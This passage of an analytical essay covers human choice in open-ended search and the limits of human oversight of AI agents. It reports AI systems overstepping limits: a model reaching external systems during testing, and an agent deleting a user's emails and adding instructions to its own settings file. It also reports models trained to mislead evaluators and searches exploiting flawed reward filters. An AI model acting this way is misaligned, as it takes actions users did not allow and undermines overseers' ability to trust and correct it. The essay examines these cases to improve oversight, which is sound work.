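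It is harder to know when to interrupt an open-ended search. A programmer can often see that an agent is editing the wrong file, but a strange picture halfway through a run is not a sign that anything has gone wrong. Watching also takes attention that the service should save. A sensible compromise would be to let people stop a run at any time and keep everything found so far, without expecting them to watch.

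### The criteria that remain

Removing the success test leaves plenty of other criteria in place. Each of them keeps some pictures from the person without anybody rejecting those pictures by eye:

| Part of the service | Example of a criterion | What it can keep from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Small networks of simple functions | Pictures with fine, irregular detail |
| Variation | Only small mutations | Pictures that need several changes at once |
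| Descriptors | Symmetry and amount of detail | A second good picture with the same symmetry and detail |
| Quality filter | An AI model must recognise an object | Odd shapes that could have become objects |
| Display | The twenty highest-scoring kinds | Everything else in the archive |

The quality filter needs the most care, because a long search can exploit its mistakes, as happened with the "starfish" that was only orange and blue. A filter that rejected only blank pictures, exact duplicates and networks that fail to run could do less harm. The archive would then contain more rubbish, so people would rely more on the descriptors and the display to find good pictures.

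A developer can also reintroduce a success test by accident through the display. If the developer trains the service by rewarding it whenever somebody picks one of its pictures, the service will learn to show whatever people pick most readily. Drexler discusses a similar problem with AI advice and suggests judging an option by what would happen if the person took it, regardless of how likely they are to take it.

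For a picture, that would mean finding out what people later bred from it, which may take many runs. In the meantime, the service could fill a few places on the screen at random.

People can change all of these criteria between runs. To do that sensibly, they need to know what the criteria were, so the log should record the settings as well as the candidates.

### How much of the search do people steer?

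Suppose a person uses the service for 50 runs. Each run creates 10,000 candidates and shows 20, and the person picks one to start the next run. In total, the service creates 500,000 candidates and the person sees 1,000 of them, or 0.2%. Viewing those 1,000 takes about 17 minutes at one second per picture.

The person's contribution can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one picture from 20 supplies at most log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. For all the runs together, the maximum is

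50 × log₂ 20 ≈ 216 bits

This is enough to distinguish about 10⁶⁵ different sequences of choices. The person supplies fewer bits if the choices are predictable. If an observer could always narrow the choice to four pictures beforehand, the person would supply at most 2 bits per run, or 100 bits in total.

Narrowing 10,000 candidates to one takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The program contributes 9.0 of these by reducing the candidates to 20, and the person contributes the remaining 4.3, about a third. Even this overstates the person's share, because it ignores the thousands of parents the program picked during the run, which determined the 10,000 candidates.

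Other arrangements give people more influence. Somebody who picked one of fifteen pictures in each of the 151 generations behind an average Picbreeder image would have supplied up to 590 bits. In Woolley and Stanley's hard maze, people made one choice for roughly every 234 robots, while here they make one for every 10,000 candidates. The same 500,000 candidates could also be divided differently:

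| Runs | Candidates per run | Shown per run | Pictures seen in total | Maximum human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 216 bits |
| 50 | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 332 bits |
| 250 | 2,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 500 bits |
| 500 | 1,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 2,161 bits |

Showing five times as many pictures per run increases the number of bits by only about 50%. Letting people choose more often is a better use of their attention, at least by this measure. In the third plan, they look at no more pictures than in the first, but their choices supply more than twice as many bits. But each run has less time to find anything different from its starting point, and four pictures may not represent what it found well.

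Bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much the choice affects the search. If the program fills the screen at random, its selection still accounts for 9.0 bits but favors no particular direction, and the person may be doing most of the steering. If it shows the highest scorers, the scoring also affects the direction. The person's choice could also matter very little if the search returns to the same foxes and mushrooms wherever it starts. A developer could check this by starting separate runs from several of the 20 pictures and comparing the archives.

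Under the first plan, a person chooses where each run begins, and the program's rules largely determine what it finds. I think this control can still be valuable, because someone who notices that a pair of eyes looks like wheels may need to make only one choice, though the service must first show them that picture.

### Which parts of open-ended search survive

An exploration service can easily run without a target. The person may have one in mind, as some Picbreeder users did, but nothing in the run rejects a candidate for failing to resemble it. This holds only if the filter and the descriptors don't themselves act as a target. A filter that accepts only pictures of cars, for example, would impose a target even without a success test.

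An exploration service would keep stepping stones in its log, but people would see fewer of them. A Picbreeder user saw every generation of a session, including the one in which the alien face's eyes began to slide down the picture. The service might create that picture as candidate 4,000 and show only its descendants from 6,000 candidates later. Nobody would then have a reason to look for the earlier picture in the log. The service could show a few ancestors alongside each picture it displays, so that a person could go back and branch from one.

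People can act on new interests between runs but not during one, so a series of 50 runs gives them 49 opportunities. In one respect this is better than a single long run of MAP-Elites, which can't add a descriptor partway through. A person who becomes interested in wheels can add the number of round shapes as a descriptor, and the service can then re-sort everything it has stored before starting the next run.

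Whether the service has many choosers depends on how people use it. If each archive is private to one customer, nobody can start from another user's alien face and evolve it into a car. Users would have to publish their archives and let others branch from them. They would also need to use different descriptors and filters, because otherwise even a thousand users would be choosing from archives with the same gaps.

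Long lineages are the criterion that an exploration service preserves best, because the output of one run can be the input of the next. A person can continue for as long as they like, and someone else can take over later.

### Every run ends, but the search need not

Picbreeder combined short sessions with long lineages, and an exploration service would do the same with larger steps. If each run adds 30 generations to the chosen lineage, 50 runs add 1,500.

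More generally, if each run costs at most B and adds g generations, n runs cost at most n × B and add n × g generations. Fixing B limits each run, but it doesn't limit the whole search unless somebody also fixes n. This is good for open-endedness, since the search can continue without any single run lasting forever. But it's misleading to call the service "bounded" without saying that the bound applies to each run.

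Drexler describes the same pattern in AI research, where every task can have a fixed scope and duration, yet the tasks together can keep improving AI technology "without obvious bound". Drexler also accepts that a system of bounded services may tend to acquire resources and preserve itself, as an economy does, even if no single service has that goal.

Ngo is particularly concerned about an overseer, a service that assigns work to all the others and might need to run for a very long time to carry out and monitor complex plans. In an exploration service, the equivalent would be a scheduler that picks a picture from each archive and starts the next run. Every run would still end on time, but the stop in step 6 would only pause the overall process. Limiting that process therefore requires separate rules about total spending, the number of runs and who may start one.

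A lineage that can grow forever won't necessarily keep producing anything new. As networks grow, a fixed budget of 10,000 candidates covers a smaller share of the possible changes. If nobody changes the descriptors, later runs may also mostly produce kinds already in the archive. People would probably have to increase the budget, change the settings or return to an older, simpler ancestor.

### What a full test would involve

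The exploration service is a proposal, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested the whole procedure. Researchers have tested several of its parts, including short novelty searches between human choices, grids of varied designs, and AI models that choose images. None of these experiments combined open-ended runs, people choosing between them, and a check on what others later made from the results.

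A direct test could compare four conditions, each with enough computing for 500,000 candidates. In the first, people would choose between 50 runs. In the second, people would see only the archive from a single long run. In the third, the program would choose at random from the same kind of 20-picture screen, and in the fourth, an AI model would choose. New participants, who didn't know where the pictures came from, would then pick some to continue.

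The random condition matters most because, without it, researchers couldn't tell whether people had chosen well or the search had simply benefited from 50 fresh starts. The test should also follow the pictures through several more rounds of breeding, because an appealing picture may still be a poor stepping stone.

### The pressure to remove the chooser

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Amdahl's law to explain why waiting for a person between runs holds back the process more as machines improve. The law states that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose a run takes ten minutes and the person takes five to choose. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the cycle shrinks from 15 minutes to 5.1, so it is only about three times as fast, and the person's choice now takes 98% of the time. An AI model that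 chose in one second would make the cycle more than 40 times faster again.

Gwern's example of where this leads is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. For some years, people added a good deal by choosing among the programs' suggested moves. By about 2007, their choices increasingly introduced errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. Ngo expects something similar in companies, where there will be no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous.

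Drexler still expects senior people to keep making strategic decisions, because those decisions are rarely urgent and mistakes have serious consequences. That is plausible for people who already have authority and want to keep it, but less reassuring for an employee who reviews screens of candidates all day while a competitor uses a model for the same work.

The pressure to automate selection should also vary with what people want from the search. Someone who breeds pictures for pleasure gains nothing by handing over the choosing. A company looking for a drug cares about the result, so it has reason to pay a person to choose only if their choices improve it.

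Runs may also become longer without anyone deciding to remove the chooser. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* attributes part of the change to experienced users becoming more comfortable letting the agent proceed.

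These figures describe early 2026 and a small fraction of use. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and almost all turn lengths below the longest 1% barely changed. Still, the users with the longest runs may be the best guide to how people would treat an exploration service, which is meant to run unattended.

Chess players could learn from the results of games that human choices had started to do harm, but an open-ended search has no success test that would show this. A company could easily show that a model chooses faster and more cheaply than a person. To learn which of them picks better stepping stones, it would have to keep both sets of choices and follow what descends from them.

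## What human choice can and cannot catch

A person who picks good stepping stones may also notice when a search is heading toward something harmful. This matters little when the search produces pictures, but researchers now apply open-ended search to computer programs and AI agents, which can do damage. Whether human choice prevents that damage depends largely on what the person sees and when.

### Three papers on open-ended AI and safety

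The designer of an open-ended search sets only the conditions under which things develop. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, compare this to regulating an economy, and see a basic tension between creativity and control. They cite foxes that breeders made tame within 30 generations, which suggests that selection can reshape what evolution has produced. But they also cite the cane toads that people released in Australia, which caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve.

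Ecoffet and colleagues call human input "one hope" for making such searches safer. People could select candidates, change the incentives partway through, or stop an agent that is causing harm. Woolley and Stanley's maze experiments showed that people can make a search more efficient, but not that they make its products safer. Ecoffet and colleagues also worry that guiding searches at scale would require too much human attention, and suggest using models of human preferences for some of the guidance. A search could then exploit those models' mistakes, as one did with the orange-and-blue "starfish".

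Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put more weight on understanding. They call a system open-ended for an observer if its products keep surprising the observer but become easier to predict as the observer studies more of them. If people can no longer follow a system's products, the system is hard to oversee and, by this definition, no longer open-ended for them. Citing Picbreeder, they suggest keeping people in the loop as one way to guide such systems, but they consider directing a search without losing its open-endedness an unsolved problem.

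In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety check goes out of date as the search continues. Given what an observer knows today, the harm they expect from the tenth artifact may be within the limit they accept, while the harm they expect from the five-hundredth would exceed it. The danger depends on what the artifacts can do, not on novelty alone, since a search could produce surprising but harmless pictures forever. Sheth and colleagues therefore allow more freedom in art and games than in science or robotics.

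All three papers hold that the lack of a fixed objective makes these systems hard to steer, and that people can help. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may even be desirable for evolved agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, as humans did when they invented birth control. Sheth and colleagues treat such departures mainly as a risk, and want safety work done before large-scale deployment. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness to advance together.

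Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. I think this is too strong. Cutting off a picture-breeding program's internet access makes it safer without making its pictures less novel or slower to produce.

### What a person adds

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for how much dirt it collects. It might learn to puncture its own bag so it can collect the same dirt repeatedly. A person choosing among robots would reject this one on sight, even if nobody had written a rule against puncturing bags. People can apply values they have never fully stated, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the search will produce.

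An experiment with AI agents gives this some support. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares people who wrote rules for an agent in advance with people who approved its actions as they came up. Among the first 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the direction makes sense, because it is hard to foresee every action that will need a rule.

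People can also change a search's direction without first defining a new objective, and their choices leave a record. Sheth and colleagues worry that people cannot reconstruct how an open-ended system reached a particular result. Recording who continued which candidate solves part of this problem, since people can then trace the lineage and see where to go back to.

The record is less reliable about people's reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and sometimes to explain why. In four of each person's 20 choices, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People did not object to 91% of these swaps, and some wrote confident reasons for preferring an answer they had rejected. The texts were unfamiliar and the choices had little consequence, but Wu cites a similar result for photographs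 of faces. A log should therefore store the options shown as well as the person's explanation.

### Harm during a run

A budget limits the time and computing a run can use and the actions it can take. A person chooses which line to continue only after the run has finished, so that choice cannot limit the run itself.

Suppose one program in 10,000 deletes files outside its own folder, and an exploration service must run every candidate to measure its behaviour. A search of 10,000 candidates then has a 63% chance of including at least one such program. The person can reject that program afterwards, but this won't restore the files. Cutting the search to 1,000 candidates lowers the chance to just under 10%. Giving each candidate a disposable copy of the files is much better, because deletions then do no harm.

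Real systems have already acted outside their intended limits. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing, after which the company tightened network access and permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Limiting a model's running time reduces those opportunities, but a forbidden action may take only a second.

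Sheth and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask first, but the agent lost that instruction when its working memory filled up. A restriction on the email account itself would still have applied.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose research on a harder version of the problem, which they call *selective discovery*, where the goal is to find good candidates without ever testing a catastrophic one. In their simplest benchmark, novelty search must find as many robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall, so the program would have to predict crashes in advance. Simulation helps, but a robot that behaves well in a simulator may still fail in the real world.

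### Why a picture is safer to breed than a program

Picbreeder users can learn nearly everything a picture will do by looking at it. The picture may offend somebody, but it can't open a file or send a message. Its network can have a hidden structure that spoils its offspring, as the trained copy of the Skull did. However, the next user will see those offspring before choosing any.

A program can behave well in a demonstration and badly with other inputs. A program with 20 on/off settings has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a demonstration may show only one of them. An agent is even harder to judge because it can choose actions, remember earlier events and sometimes change its own instructions.

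*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) gives an example from coding sessions with AI assistants. The AI wrote a function for updating a user's profile that trusted the user ID in the incoming request. Anybody could edit another person's profile by changing the ID, although the page would look normal. Of the 14 participants, one noticed this immediately, and another found a different problem by asking the AI about security. The other 12 either didn't check security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

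People are much better at catching surface errors than errors that break a rule. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which figures counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

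Visible faults also affect how much people use a tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and varied how often it made mistakes. People who saw more mistakes used it less.

One remedy is to make hidden effects visible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. An exploration service could run each program in an isolated copy and list the files it changed. This would still miss behaviour that the trial didn't trigger, so someone with the right expertise should inspect a program before anyone uses it outside the copy.

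### Candidates that win by appealing to the chooser

A service that keeps the 20 most convincing research proposals out of 10,000 will favour good writing as well as good ideas. Training can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. The reward came from an imperfect model of human approval, and the language model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

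When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations hadn't improved with the answers, and evaluators often marked that they were unsure. A person may therefore pass over a correct candidate because its explanation is poor.

The developer can reduce this problem by not training the service on people's picks. Where a test exists, its result should appear next to the proposal, and researchers should test a few unappealing candidates too. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. That suits a choice between two security programs, but it could spoil an open-ended search, where people may discover what they want only when they see it.

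### Options left out of the archive

Suppose a service searches for programs that tidy a folder, and sorts them into cells by speed and length. One program permanently deletes old files, while another moves them to a recycling bin but takes slightly longer. If both fall in the same cell, the service keeps only the faster one, and the safer program disappears without anyone having rejected it. The person sees 20 programs that all delete files permanently.

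Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system must bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. This is difficult because the system must estimate what is important before anyone has looked. When the artifacts are programs, adding reversibility as a descriptor would help by giving the recycling-bin program its own cell. Someone who didn't choose the original descriptors could search the rejected candidates for other omissions.

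### Drift over many acceptable choices

Each choice in a lineage can be reasonable even if the final result is not. If every accepted version of a program collects 5% more personal data than its parent, the fiftieth collects about 11.5 times as much as the original. A person who compares each version only with its parent may never notice the total increase.

Sheth and colleagues report a related case in which OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own settings file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues suggest *complexity budgets*, which can limit how much successive artifacts differ. But a limit of 5% per step would have allowed all the growth in the example, so the service also needs to compare each candidate with the first artifact in its lineage.

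The service could fix a few properties, such as which data a program may read, and let everything else drift. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying a search partway through and continuing each copy with different random choices. If the copies soon differ widely, people should check the lineage more often.

### Approval without scrutiny

In a survey of 1,503 Americans, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found that many respondents reported checking AI output, but experiments are less reassuring.

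Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, a permission prompt showed an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

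Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers, already marked right or wrong, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. When the fair grade was 8, teachers' own grades were off by about 1.4 points on average if they were told the suggestion came from a colleague, and by 1.6 if they were told it came from an AI. The researchers estimated the increase at 22% in a regression. When the fair grade was 2, the stated source made no clear difference, so the teachers were not simply deferring to AI. Many errors remained even though the teachers could see which answers were correct.

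At work, people also have to keep up with the volume of AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. Perhaps some of the earlier reviewing had been unnecessary, or automated reviewers caught what people missed. These measures also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

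*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI projects typically reviewed changes with signs of AI use less often than other changes. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for much of it.

Asking people for fewer, larger decisions could help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends reviewing plans before an agent carries them out and flagging irreversible actions. An exploration service has an advantage because it asks for one choice per run instead of hundreds of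 quick approvals.

Rejecting everything should also be as easy as picking something. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure themselves. Bonus payments made no clear difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Warnings may encourage some scepticism. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't, although reporting errors afterwards is easier than catching them in time.

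*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, removing output targets, and excluding people who benefit from an approval from the review. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. An exploration service could occasionally include a program with a known flaw among the 20 on screen and tell the person afterwards. If people often pick the planted program, they need better information or fewer screens per day before anyone relies on their choices.
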